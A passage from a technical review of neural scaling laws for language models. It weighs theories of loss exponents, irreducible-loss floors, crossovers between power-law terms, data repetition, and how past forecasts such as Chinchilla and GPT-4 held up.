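so the best shape is the same at every size. Width and depth then both grow as $N^{1/3}$, and their combined penalty falls as $N^{-1/3}$, with width responsible for two thirds of it. This is the same exponent that Song and colleagues obtained from the allocation of neurons.

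If the batch size and the learning-rate schedule stay comparable, training time is proportional to the number of tokens, so the data exponent is 1/3 as well. With two equal exponents and $C\approx6ND$, the best model size and the best amount of data both grow as $C^{1/2}$, and

$$L-L_0\propto\left(C^{1/2}\right)^{-1/3}=C^{-1/6}.$$

Halving the reducible loss takes 64 times as much compute.

### Fits to three families of models

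Liu and Gore fixed the exponents at these values and fitted only the coefficients and the floor. As a check, they also left the exponents free, and the fits to four Pythia models gave training-time exponents between 0.31 and 0.37. The table shows the other free fits, including those for Farseer, a family in which width grows in exact proportion to depth.

| Runs | Exponent | Predicted | Fitted freely |
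|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | Width | 1 | 0.87 ± 0.06 |
| Chinchilla | Depth | 1 | 0.97 ± 0.20 |
| Chinchilla | Data | 0.333 | 0.34 ± 0.01 |
| Farseer | Model size | 0.333 | 0.30 ± 0.01 |
| Farseer | Data | 0.333 | 0.349 ± 0.009 |

All the values are near the predictions, although Farseer's size exponent is about three standard errors below the prediction. Liu and Gore call the match broad, which seems right. For Pythia, they excluded the two smallest models from the fit for width and depth, which left six numbers to determine three constants. They regard that fit as less conclusive.

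The exclusions are a bigger worry. Liu and Gore dropped the ten Chinchilla runs with the least data and the 80 of 404 Farseer runs with the highest loss, because the theory describes only large, well-trained models. But they chose how many runs to drop by minimizing the standard errors of the fit with fixed exponents. Those errors shrink when the formula fits better, so this rule tends to remove runs that the formula fits poorly. The fits with free exponents used the same reduced sets.

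The uncertainty in the Chinchilla data exponent is also much larger than ± 0.01. Different analyses of these runs have given 0.28, 0.30, 0.34, 0.37 and 0.45. When *On the origin of neural scaling laws* fitted a separate curve for each model size, most of the exponents were between 0.3 and 0.6, with a mean of 0.41. Separate curves are bound to fit better because they have more constants, but this much variation is evidence against a formula in which extra data helps models of every size equally. These results are compatible with an exponent of 1/3 and with many other values.

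The compute law has better support than Liu and Gore's own check. They found the best model size for each compute budget using curves with the 1/3 exponents built in. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* instead used a small neural network to learn the shape of the loss surface from the Chinchilla runs, and got a compute exponent of 0.16, very close to 1/6.

If the exponents are fixed, the practical questions are about the coefficients, which are hard to measure accurately. The best number of tokens per parameter is the cube of a ratio of two coefficients, so cubing magnifies small errors in the ratio. Liu and Gore fitted the same 235 Chinchilla runs twice, once with separate terms for width and depth and once with a single term for size. The first fit implies a best value of 36 tokens per parameter, and the second implies 24.

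### Changing the text or the network

Each family has its own training data, but large general-purpose corpora may well have similar statistics. A theory in which the text sets the exponent could then predict about 1/3 for all of them. None of these fits varies the text while holding everything else constant, which researchers have to do to tell the theories apart.

*On the origin of neural scaling laws* trained two-layer transformers on several tasks, the simplest of which was predicting random walks between linked points. The data for this task had no power laws, but the loss still followed them, and they fitted it several times better than exponential curves did. Liu and Gore cite this result as support for their general view.

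The exponents themselves give them less support. The experiments moved in stages from random walks to real text. One stage used sequences in which each token depends only on the one before it, with word-pair frequencies taken from real text. Others used text that small transformers had generated.

| Training data | Size exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk, 1,000 points | 0.67 ± 0.13 | 0.68 ± 0.02 |
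| Random walk, 8,000 points | 1.03 ± 0.13 | 0.75 ± 0.01 |
| Word pairs | 0.98 ± 0.10 | 0.55 ± 0.05 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 0.55 ± 0.06 | 0.47 ± 0.06 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 0.50 ± 0.09 | 0.46 ± 0.05 |
| Real web text | 0.50 ± 0.13 | 0.41 ± 0.09 |

The ranges are standard deviations across separate fits. The size exponent falls by half from word pairs to real text, and nearly all of that drop occurs at the first step. The data exponent changes less.

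This comparison is hard to reconcile with fixed exponents because the network, the vocabulary and the method of counting parameters were the same for both kinds of data. Most of the parameters in the narrower networks were in the embedding table, which grows in proportion to width. A loss that falls as $1/m$ would therefore give a size exponent ranging from about 0.95 for the narrowest networks to 0.60 for the widest. That prediction is the same for both kinds of data, but the measured exponents were 0.98 for word pairs and 0.50 for real text.

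Liu and Gore could reply that their theory applies only to large models with peaked targets. Word pairs leave much more uncertainty about the next token, with an estimated floor of 5.4 nats against 3.2 for real text, and two layers are too few to average over. The experiment therefore shows that data can change exponents in small transformers, but leaves open whether it does in large ones. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* also warns that its exponents depend on the range of runs in the fit, and that its random-walk exponents required a careful search for good training settings.

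Changes to training also changed the exponent. On real text, another set of two-layer networks had a size exponent of 0.35 instead of 0.50. These networks were trained with a different rule for scaling initial weights and learning rates with width, but also with longer contexts and larger batches, so the rule may not be the whole cause. In a case that Liu and Gore cite in their favour, a newer optimizer called Muon gave a constant speedup over the usual Adam, but the exponent stayed similar.

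In *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) report the most direct intervention on a mechanism. They compared ordinary attention with linear attention, which has no softmax and uses the raw match between tokens as a weight. They also varied how quickly the variance of the data fell from one direction to the next. In an easy task, the network had to copy the label of the most relevant example. With linear attention, the loss fell as a power of depth, and the exponent depended on the data. In a harder task, which required averaging the labels of the two most relevant examples, ordinary attention gave a depth exponent close to 1 for every dataset they tried.

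So softmax appears to determine whether the data affect the exponent. However, the two power laws come from different tasks, because ordinary attention solved the easy task perfectly with one layer and linear attention stopped improving on the hard task after one or two layers. The design also favours an exponent of 1, because the basic model's output is exactly an average of its layers' predictions. Peng and colleagues saw similar signs in networks closer to a standard transformer, but say the mechanism may not operate in full language models.

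Two older results count against the simplest claims on both sides. As Cagnetta and colleagues note, Sorscher and colleagues showed in 2022 that choosing training examples carefully can make the loss fall faster than any power law. If data affected only coefficients, selection would lower the curve without changing its form. In the other result, convolutional networks did better on artificial hierarchical data than the theory of Cagnetta and colleagues predicted, while transformers matched the prediction. The data was the same for both, so its statistics alone could not have determined how the loss fell. Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that other designs might have larger data exponents on natural text too.

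### Does the floor explain the gap?

Cagnetta and colleagues predicted and measured data exponents of about 0.19 for TinyStories and 0.14 for WikiText, both far below 1/3. Liu and colleagues object that this analysis ignores the floor, an omission they blamed in an earlier paper for Kaplan and colleagues' data exponent of 0.095.

The floor can have an effect of this size. It would have to make up 44 percent of the TinyStories loss for a true exponent of 1/3 to look like 0.185, and 58 percent of the WikiText loss for it to look like 0.141. Neither share is implausible, since the floor makes up 87 percent of Chinchilla's loss under the published constants. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* found that leaving out the floor nearly halved the size exponent in the Pythia models. But correcting Michaud and colleagues' value of 0.083 by the same factor still gives only about 0.16.

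A large floor would also bend the curve. If the true exponent were 1/3, a slope of 0.141 should fall to about 0.085 after a tenfold increase in data. The TinyStories slope did fall as the datasets grew, although the shortness of the stories could also explain that. The WikiText slope rose slightly. Liu and Gore suggest that the exponents of Cagnetta and colleagues belong to an early stage of learning, when the output probabilities are still fairly flat and the data matter more, which could explain a rising slope. If they are right, the floor does not explain why the two theories differ on WikiText.

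Subtracting the floor also raises the predicted exponent, so $\gamma/(2\beta)$ could reach 1/3 for WikiText too, but only if $\gamma$ were about 0.63. The compression-based estimate of $\gamma$, which allowed for a floor, is about 0.2 and implies a data exponent of 0.11. That estimate may be unreliable, but it would have to be too low by a factor of three. The floor could therefore account for the whole gap on TinyStories, but the evidence is against this for WikiText.

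The two theories may describe different limits. Cagnetta and colleagues ask what a model can learn from a fixed amount of text, and they train their GPT-2-style models on it many times. Liu and Gore ask how much a given amount of optimization improves a model trained on each token only once. Both limits could be real, and the loss would then contain a term for each. The term with the smaller exponent would dominate at large scale, so fixing the exponent at 1/3 would be right only for text whose own exponent is above 1/3.

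### One set of runs, different what-if answers

A theory can match Chinchilla with an exponent of 1/3 for several reasons, and the reasons matter once something changes.

| Change | Liu and Gore | Rival theory |
|---|---|---|
| Move to text with different correlations | Data exponent stays at 1/3 | Cagnetta and colleagues: it changes with $\gamma/(2\beta)$ |
| Make rare features more common | Width exponent stays at 1 | Michaud and colleagues: the size exponent falls |
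| Train longer on the same text | Loss keeps falling if the text is varied enough | Cagnetta and colleagues: loss stops near the entropy at the horizon |
| Add layers without widening | Loss falls towards a limit set by width | Song and colleagues: no improvement |

Researchers could test these answers on artificial languages of the kind Cagnetta and colleagues describe, in which $\gamma$ and $\beta$ can vary independently. More runs on similar web text would not show which answer is right. The same transformer could be trained, for a single pass and with the same schedule, on three languages in which $\gamma/(2\beta)$ is 0.15, 0.33 and 0.60. If Liu and Gore are right, the data exponent should be 1/3 every time. If Cagnetta and colleagues are right, it should equal $\gamma/(2\beta)$. If both limits exist, it should be 0.15 in the first language and about 1/3 in the other two.

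Settling the argument about the floor requires knowing its value independently, which is possible for text generated by a trained transformer. The generator assigns a probability to every token it produces, so averaging the negative logarithm of those probabilities over a large sample gives the floor as precisely as needed. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* treats the entropy of such text as infeasible to compute, which it would be if estimating it required counting whole sequences.

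Under Liu and Gore's hypothesis, a developer moving to a new kind of data needs only a few small runs to fit the new coefficients and floor, because the exponents carry over. If a data-based theory is right, the developer has to measure the new exponents first. The exponent can make a considerable difference to the predicted loss. If limited data adds 0.2 nats to the loss of a pilot run, training on 10,000 times as much text reduces this penalty to 0.009 nats with an exponent of 1/3, but only to 0.055 nats with an exponent of 0.14.

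A forecast of total loss would still depend on the floor. Liu and Gore's two fits to the Chinchilla runs use the same fixed exponents but have floors of 1.785 and 1.762. For 10 trillion parameters and 200 trillion tokens, assuming the best shape, the fits predict losses of 1.82 and 1.80. The 0.02-nat difference is more than half of the reducible loss remaining under either fit.

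## Where should a derived power law stop holding?

Even a correctly derived exponent gives a wrong forecast once a slower-falling term dominates the loss. The scale at which the dominant term changes is called a crossover, and it can be calculated with a little algebra.

### A slope that changes

Suppose that the reducible loss has two terms,

$$L-E=a\,x^{-\alpha_1}+b\,x^{-\alpha_2},\qquad \alpha_1>\alpha_2,$$

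where $x$ is the scale as a multiple of the largest run in the fit. At the edge of the fitted range $x$ is 1, so $a$ and $b$ are the sizes of the two terms there. The local slope on a log-log plot, ignoring its minus sign, is

$$\frac{\alpha_1\,a\,x^{-\alpha_1}+\alpha_2\,b\,x^{-\alpha_2}}{a\,x^{-\alpha_1}+b\,x^{-\alpha_2}}.$$

This is an average of the two exponents, weighted by each term's share of the reducible loss. The slow term catches up with the fast one when $x^{\alpha_1-\alpha_2}=a/b$, which gives

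$$x^*=\left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/(\alpha_1-\alpha_2)}.$$

With exponents of 0.34 and 0.10, the crossover depends on $a/b$ raised to the power 4.2. If the slow term is one tenth as large as the fast one at the edge of the fitted range, the two become equal after about 15,000 times more scale, but if it is one third as large, they become equal after only about 100 times more. A forecaster therefore needs a good estimate of a small part of the loss to predict the crossover even roughly.

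The table shows the local slope in both cases. The first row is for the smallest Chinchilla model, which has 1/229 as many parameters as the largest, and the fourth is for a model with 10 trillion parameters.

| Scale relative to the edge of the fitted range | Slow term one tenth as large | Slow term one third as large |
|---|---|---|
| 1/229 | 0.334 | 0.320 |
| 1 | 0.318 | 0.280 |
| 100 | 0.284 | 0.220 |
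| 625 | 0.263 | 0.194 |
| 15,000 | 0.220 | 0.155 |

The change is very gradual. With these exponents, scale must increase by a factor of 90 million for the slow term's share of the reducible loss to rise from 10 to 90 percent.

An adjustable floor can hide even the larger of these two slow terms. The size penalty in the published Chinchilla formula is 0.138 nats at 16 billion parameters. If we add a slow term one third as large at that size, a single power law with a floor can match the sum at the smallest, middle and largest sizes in the fitted range. This power law has an exponent of 0.33 and a floor that is 0.029 nats too high, and it stays within about 0.0005 nats of the true curve across the range. For comparison, *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) sets a resolution threshold of 0.002 bits per byte for its own training runs, which is about 0.006 nats per token if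 a token averages four bytes. A theorist who had derived an exponent of 1/3 would take this fit as confirmation.

At 10 trillion parameters, the fitted curve overestimates the total loss by only 0.008 nats. But it puts the reducible loss at 0.019 nats when the true figure is 0.040, so it understates by about half how much a still larger model could gain. A forecaster who knew the floor exactly and applied the derived exponent of 0.34 to all the reducible loss would underestimate the total loss, predicting 0.021 nats above the floor instead of 0.040.

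### Errors in the exponent and the floor

Even without a hidden term, an error in the exponent distorts a forecast more the further it extends. Increasing the scale by a factor of $k$ multiplies the reducible loss by $k^{-\alpha}$, so an error of $\delta$ in the exponent multiplies the forecast of that loss by $k^{\delta}$ or $k^{-\delta}$. The table compares the published Chinchilla data exponent, the theoretical value of 1/3 and the refitted exponent.

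| Exponent | Left after 10 times more data | After 1,000 times | After a million times | Data increase needed to leave a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 52% | 14% | 2.1% | 3,700 times |
| 1/3 | 46% | 10% | 1.0% | 1,000 times |
| 0.37 | 43% | 8% | 0.6% | 500 times |

In a forecast of total loss, these differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the floor. But estimates of how much text a given improvement will take differ by up to a factor of seven across the three exponents.

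The effect of a wrong floor on the fitted exponent has a simple form. If the assumed floor is too high by $\delta$, the local slope of the remaining loss appears to be

$$\alpha\,\frac{L-E}{L-E-\delta},$$

which is too steep, and increasingly so at larger scale. A floor that is too low makes the slope too shallow. Consider the Chinchilla size penalty again, with unlimited data and a true exponent of 0.34. Drawing a straight line through the smallest and largest models gives an exponent of 0.29 if the assumed floor is 0.05 nats too low and 0.41 if it is 0.05 nats too high.

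These errors partly cancel within the fitted range, where the two lines miss the true curve by at most 0.02 to 0.03 nats. A discrepancy of that size could be detectable with good data. Beyond that range the errors cancel less, and at 10 trillion parameters one forecast is 0.037 nats too low and the other is 0.041 nats too high. The line with the low floor predicts a loss below what an ideal predictor could reach.

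A derived exponent is useful because it prevents the fit from trading the exponent off against the floor. If a theorist fixes the exponent at 1/3 when it is really 0.34, the curve through the same two models puts the floor only 0.006 nats too low, and the forecast at 10 trillion parameters is off by 0.005 nats. But if the exponent were badly wrong, the floor would shift to compensate, and the fit might still look acceptable.

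### Formulas with breaks

Some researchers make the formula flexible enough to bend instead of deriving where it should. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a curve made of several power laws joined smoothly, a form they borrowed from astrophysics. With one break, it is

$$y=E+k\,x^{-c_0}\left(1+\left(\frac{x}{d}\right)^{1/f}\right)^{-c_1 f}.$$

The slope is $c_0$ far below the break at $d$, where the large bracket is close to one, and $c_0+c_1$ far above it. A smaller $f$ makes the break sharper. Every additional break multiplies the formula by another bracket and adds three constants to fit.

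The sum of two power laws is a special case with $d=x^*$, $c_1=\alpha_2-\alpha_1$ and $f=1/(\alpha_1-\alpha_2)$. The sharpness of its crossover depends only on the gap between the exponents, which is why the crossover between 0.34 and 0.10 is so gradual. A sum of positive, shrinking terms can only become shallower as scale increases, so an omitted, slowly decaying term cannot explain a measured curve that becomes steeper.

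Caballero and Gupta's team fitted their formula and four simpler ones, including a pure power law and a power law with a floor, to smaller runs and tested them on larger ones. Their formula gave the best extrapolation on 69 percent of the image-classification tasks, compared with 14 percent for the next best formula, and on 75 percent of the language tasks, compared with 10 percent. One break was usually enough. They also extrapolated accurately to scales ten times larger than the fitted runs. These results are good evidence for the formula over short distances, but reaching 10 trillion parameters means extrapolating more than 600-fold beyond Chinchilla's fitted range.

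The formula can't predict a sharp break well beyond the data. The longer version of *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) shows this with networks learning to add four-digit numbers. Their error starts falling along a steeper power law at about 415 training examples. The formula extrapolated the curve accurately only if the fit included runs with at least 720 examples, past the break. The team then removed the random variation between runs by simulating points from the fitted formula. Even so, the fit had to include points at 415 examples or more, so an unlimited number of smaller runs would not have been enough.

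*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to several quantities at once, such as model size, data, training steps and learning rate. On Chinchilla's runs, the unified formula had a typical extrapolation error of 0.4 percent of the loss, compared with 1.7 percent for the standard formula. Like the earlier formula, it can extrapolate past a break only if some of the fitted runs lie close to that break.

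They also compared the full formula with three stripped-down versions, which is more informative about theory. With enough breaks, any of the four can approximate any continuous positive curve over a finite range, so none is more flexible than the others. The full version still extrapolated best on 89 percent of the language tasks and 61 percent of the vision tasks. Its advantage comes from built-in structure, such as a separate limit for each resource that can run short and a separate term for overfitting, where a network learns its training examples at the expense of new ones. Structure chosen by looking at many curves can therefore improve extrapolation even when no exponent has been derived.

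Curves this flexible also need a measure of uncertainty. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) points out that most methods produce only a single best estimate. Such an estimate doesn't give the probability that the slope will change beyond the last data point.

### When the text runs out

A derivation can predict where a power law will stop holding if one of the derivation's assumptions fails at a scale someone can calculate. In Maloney and colleagues' model, that scale depends on the number of latent directions, which nobody knows for text. The theory of Cagnetta and colleagues implies a change once the horizon reaches the second stage of decay in WikiText's correlations. Developers are most likely to reach the limit on unrepeated data first, and that limit is much easier to check. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prescriptive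 Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* that the Chinchilla law assumes a model sees each token only once, and a developer can count the distinct tokens in a corpus before training starts.

The condition matters more each year because, according to *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025), the amount of text on the web grows roughly linearly while training compute grows exponentially.

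Several of the derivations imply what should happen next. If $D$ stands for distinct examples, as it does in the geometric theory, extra passes over the same text cannot cover the data more finely, and the data penalty should level off. In 2023, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues fitted a formula with this property, which *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) also adopts. It replaces $D$ in the Chinchilla law with an effective amount of data. For $U$ distinct tokens and $R$ passes, or epochs, this is

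$$D'=U\left[1+\rho\left(1-e^{-(R-1)/\rho}\right)\right],$$

where $\rho$ is a fitted constant. The first few repeats count almost as much as new text, but $D'$ can never exceed $(1+\rho)U$.

Chai and Xiong tested the effect of repetition by training models of 23 million to 361 million parameters on web text for one to 16 epochs. They compared every repeated run with a run of the same length on fresh text, and where possible with a single pass over the same text. In about a quarter of the second set of comparisons, the repeated run ended with a higher loss than the single pass. The effective-data formula can't describe this, because in that formula repetition never raises the loss. The derivations described so far also lack a term that rises with repetition. Chai and Xiong added such a term to the Chinchilla formula, which reduced the typical error of the fit from 13 percent to 3 percent.

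They found that the extra loss compared with fresh text depends on one combination of quantities,

$$\Delta L=0.0203\,z^{1.07},\qquad z=\frac{(R-1)N}{U},$$

in bits per byte, where $N$ includes the embedding parameters. Repetition costs more when the model makes more passes and when it has fewer distinct tokens per parameter. With the total number of training tokens fixed at 20 per parameter, more passes mean both at once, and $z$ becomes $R(R-1)/20$.

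| Epochs | $z$ | Extra loss, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.0017 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.012 |
| 8 | 2.8 | 0.061 |
| 16 | 12 | 0.29 |

At two epochs, the predicted penalty for repeating text is below 0.002, the smallest difference Chai and Xiong could detect. At 16 epochs, it is about 170 times larger. A forecaster who had fitted a flexible curve to runs of one and two epochs would have seen no sign of this increase, but would have known from the token count that the fresh-text condition had failed.

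Chai and Xiong also measured the critical number of epochs, at which repeated tokens are worth half as much as fresh ones on average. It is roughly $2.7\,(D/N)^{0.24}$, or 5.5 epochs at 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, models with more than 120 billion parameters would have to repeat data from a corpus of 2.4 trillion tokens, about the size of Chinchilla's. They would reach the critical number of epochs at about 670 billion parameters and 13 trillion training tokens, far below the scale of a run with 10 trillion parameters and 200 trillion tokens.

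Chai and Xiong's formula for extra loss has a limited range too. The larger run would make 83 passes over that corpus, which gives a $z$ of about 340 and an extra loss of more than 10 bits per byte. Guessing every byte uniformly at random gives a total loss of only 8 bits per byte. The formula must therefore stop holding before that point, and their measurements don't show where.

Within its range, the formula explains why earlier studies seemed to disagree about whether larger models tolerate less repetition. When Chai and Xiong trained models on the same billion tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. When they gave each model 2.5 distinct web tokens per parameter, the best number stayed near 4 at every size from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters. In the first experiment $z$ grows with model size,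 while in the second it hardly changes.

The effect of repetition depends on the order and type of text as well as on token counts. With the same number of repeats, showing a model each part of the corpus several times in a row raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with going through the whole corpus several times. Training a 59-million-parameter model for 16 epochs on 200 million distinct tokens of code left its loss 0.16 bits per byte above the lowest reached with fewer epochs, but the same training on books caused no rise.

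The training recipe may matter most. Chai and Xiong used no weight decay, and they warn that regularization may change their constants. In *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026) increased weight decay for larger models and averaged the predictions of several separately trained ones. With these changes, the loss kept falling as they added compute on a fixed dataset, whereas it rose with earlier recipes. Their formula also has an overfitting term that grows with the number of epochs, but it subtracts another term for the benefit of averaging.

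They extend that formula to a corpus of 5 trillion tokens and $10^{29}$ FLOP, and conclude that the best set of models would have about 7,000 times as many parameters in total as Chinchilla's rule recommends. They report that their rule for training settings stayed close to the best at 16 times the compute used to fit it. This is useful evidence, but it covers only a small part of a very long extrapolation.

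Researchers have recently disagreed about how the number of epochs should change with compute once text is scarce. Vegesna and colleagues recommend more epochs as compute grows, while Lovelace and colleagues recommend fewer at large budgets. Chai and Xiong find that the best number of epochs grows roughly as the square root of compute, but only up to about the critical number. Beyond that, more compute raises the loss for every combination of model size and epochs within the range they tested. Differences in regularization probably explain part of the disagreement. All three groups could calculate from the corpus size when repetition would begin, but they had to train models to find out how it would affect the loss.

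## How have extrapolated scaling laws fared?

Since 2020, AI developers have extrapolated scaling laws far beyond the training runs used to fit them, and in some cases have then trained the larger model. The best-known of these forecasts used exponents fitted to data rather than derived from theory. They show how accurate extrapolation can be without a theory, which is the baseline a derivation would have to improve on.

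### Kaplan's advice on dividing compute

A developer with a fixed compute budget $C$ can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most of any extra compute into model size $N$. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) gives their rule as $N\propto C^{0.73}$, and since $C\approx6ND$, the amount of training text $D$ grows as $C^{0.27}$. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that size and data should grow at about the same rate, which makes both roughly proportional to $C^{0.5}$. With 1,000 times the compute, the older rule gives a model about 155 times larger, trained on about 6.5 times as much text. The newer rule makes both about 32 times larger.

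According to Li and colleagues, the older study covered models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, trained on up to 23 billion tokens, which works out to about $2\times10^{20}$ FLOP. OpenAI trained GPT-3 soon afterwards with about 1,500 times as much compute. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, so it must have been trained on about 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

We can use the Chinchilla formula to estimate how much this advice raised GPT-3's loss. With the published constants, the formula gives a loss of 2.00 nats for GPT-3's size and data, and 1.96 for a model with 51 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens, which takes the same compute. With the refitted constants, the difference is 0.016 nats instead of 0.041. The advice therefore made GPT-3 more than three times too large, but added only about 10 percent to its reducible loss. Near the best size, the benefit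 of a larger model offsets most of the harm from training on less text, so the loss barely changes. An accurate forecast of loss is therefore weak evidence that the exponents behind it are right.

Hoffmann's team attributed the disagreement to differences in procedure. They had trained larger models, varied the number of training tokens from run to run, used later checkpoints (saved copies of a model) and matched the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run. In 2024, Tomer Porian and colleagues changed such details one at a time until they could reproduce both recommendations. The causes they isolated included the length of the warm-up at the start of training, which parameters were counted, and settings that the older study had not tuned for each model size. Porian's team fitted each law to only 16 runs.

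All these causes concern how researchers ran and counted their experiments, not the structure of text. Bahri and colleagues' geometric account from 2021 did point to the newer answer before Hoffmann's team published it. It gives parameters and data the same exponent, which implies that both should grow equally. But the quantization model, published two years later, has unequal exponents, so a developer relying on theory would have had to know which one to trust.

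### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a more successful extrapolation. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of the training data. It made the prediction without using any results from the training run, by fitting a power law in compute, plus a constant for irreducible loss, to smaller models trained by the same method, each using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

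OpenAI reported "high accuracy" and published a plot of the fit, but gave no figure for the error. It also withheld GPT-4's size and training compute, so nobody outside the company can repeat the calculation. The smallest runs in the plot used about a ten-billionth of GPT-4's compute, so OpenAI fitted the curve over roughly six orders of magnitude and extrapolated it over four more.

Including a floor probably mattered more than getting the exponent exactly right. The published Chinchilla constants give a loss of 2.27 nats for a model trained with $2\times10^{21}$ FLOP on 20 tokens per parameter, and 1.84 with 10,000 times more compute. Extending the local slope without a floor would give 1.59, which is below the loss of an ideal predictor. Keeping the floor but using Liu and Gore's derived compute exponent of 1/6 would give 1.82, an error of only 0.02. Accurate extrapolation over this range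 is therefore good evidence for the form of the law, but either a fitted or a derived exponent could have produced it.

A missing floor also helps explain the apparent universality of the compute exponent in *Logarithmic-time Schedules*. Nearly all the studies it compares fitted power laws without a floor and got an exponent of about 0.05. The Chinchilla formula, which includes a floor, implies an exponent of 0.154 for the reducible loss.

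OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems from the HumanEval test. It set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and recorded its predictions before training finished. For the third-easiest group, a power law fitted to models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute predicted the result very accurately. The forecasts for the other groups were nearly as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, earlier models had done worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

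These forecasts had an unusual advantage because OpenAI had spent much of the project building training methods that behave predictably at different scales. Most forecasters have to assume that their small runs are comparable with the large one, but OpenAI had worked to make them so. The success is still weaker evidence than a series of forecasts published in advance would be, since a company has little reason to publicize a failure.

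### Larger collections of fits

For *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024), Leshem Choshen, Yang Zhang and Jacob Andreas collected losses and task scores for 485 published models and fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws to them. Other things being equal, forecasts were most accurate when the fitted models were close in size to the target. Models that differed only in their random starting point performed differently enough that training several small ones was sometimes more useful than training one larger one.

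They also found that families of models often scale alike. In many cases they could forecast a large model's performance from a single smaller model of the same design by borrowing the rest of the law from other families. This gives some support to the idea that exponents are shared, but only among existing families at sizes researchers have already tried. The resemblance might not continue at larger sizes.

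Most published scaling laws have had little testing. Li and colleagues surveyed 51 papers, and the largest model in each had between 10 million and about 7 billion parameters. Only 13 papers went beyond 2 billion. Most papers that gave the number of data points used fewer than 50. A majority of the 51 papers reported no meaningful check of their law, and the rest mainly checked it by extending it to models a few orders of magnitude larger.

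Li and colleagues then refitted three sets of runs while varying the procedure. Their own set included models of up to a billion parameters, and removing those above about 100 million substantially changed the recommended number of tokens per parameter. For budgets above $10^{22}$ FLOP, the recommended number was below 18 when they fitted only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter, and above 22 when they fitted only runs with at least 22. Training every model at one learning rate, instead of finding the best rate for each, also greatly changed the results.

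Two of their results bear on derived exponents. When they refitted the recovered Chinchilla data starting from the published constants, they got nearly the same constants back, even though searching from thousands of starting points gave a better fit. A theorist who starts a fit from a derived exponent could "confirm" it in the same way. They also tried requiring the exponents for model size and data to be equal, as some theories do. For both the recovered Chinchilla runs and their own, this brought the law much closer to the one Hoffmann and colleagues had reported. A constraint from theory may therefore stabilize a noisy fit, although closeness to a published law doesn't show that the fit predicts larger models correctly.

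Errors in loss forecasts usually look small because people report them as a percentage of total loss. Caballero and Jaini's team found a typical error of 1.7 percent for the standard formula. For Chinchilla, that would be about 0.03 nats, or 13 percent of its reducible loss under the published constants. At 10 trillion parameters, the same percentage error would be about as large as all the remaining reducible loss under the refit.

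### From loss to performance on tasks

Most people who use these forecasts care about what a model can do, so they have to convert loss into performance. Models with the same loss tend to perform similarly, even if they differ in size or amount of training data. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) revisited 46 tasks from an earlier study by Samir Gadre and colleagues to test how reliably loss predicts performance. They looked for a smooth, predictable relation, in which performance follows a straight line once the loss is suitably transformed.

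They found such a relation in 18 of the tasks, or 39 percent. In the other 28, performance worsened with scale, rose and then fell, fluctuated widely, showed no trend, or improved suddenly. They classified existing curves by shape and didn't measure forecast errors, so 39 percent isn't a success rate for extrapolation. Still, someone who assumed that a new task would follow this simple relation would have been wrong more often than right.

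The conversion also depends on which text researchers use to measure the loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two corpora, RedPajama and C4, using CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation. When they measured loss on C4, the RedPajama models seemed to improve sooner, but when they measured it on code in 100 programming languages, the order reversed. They also compared two research groups' results on the same ten tasks and found different trends on three. On one of the three, a question-answering test called BoolQ, one group's results showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses to reveal it. Better measurement may therefore make some of the irregular tasks predictable.

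Sudden improvements are harder to predict. According to *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), performance on some tasks starts to improve only when the loss falls below a threshold. If every model used in a fit has a loss above that threshold, a forecaster can predict a larger model's loss perfectly and still have no evidence about when performance will start to improve.

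Training after the prediction stage further weakens the connection between loss and capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, compared the losses of 19 open-weight reasoning models with their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Among models with the same loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the rate of improvement of the best open models. A forecast based on the 2025 relation between loss and capability would therefore have been too low for models released in 2026, even if it had predicted their loss exactly.

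### The loss curves of 2026

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published the losses of 13 OpenAI models, beginning with GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of code from the company's codebase. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since fallen below 0.8, according to overfeed.news's *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

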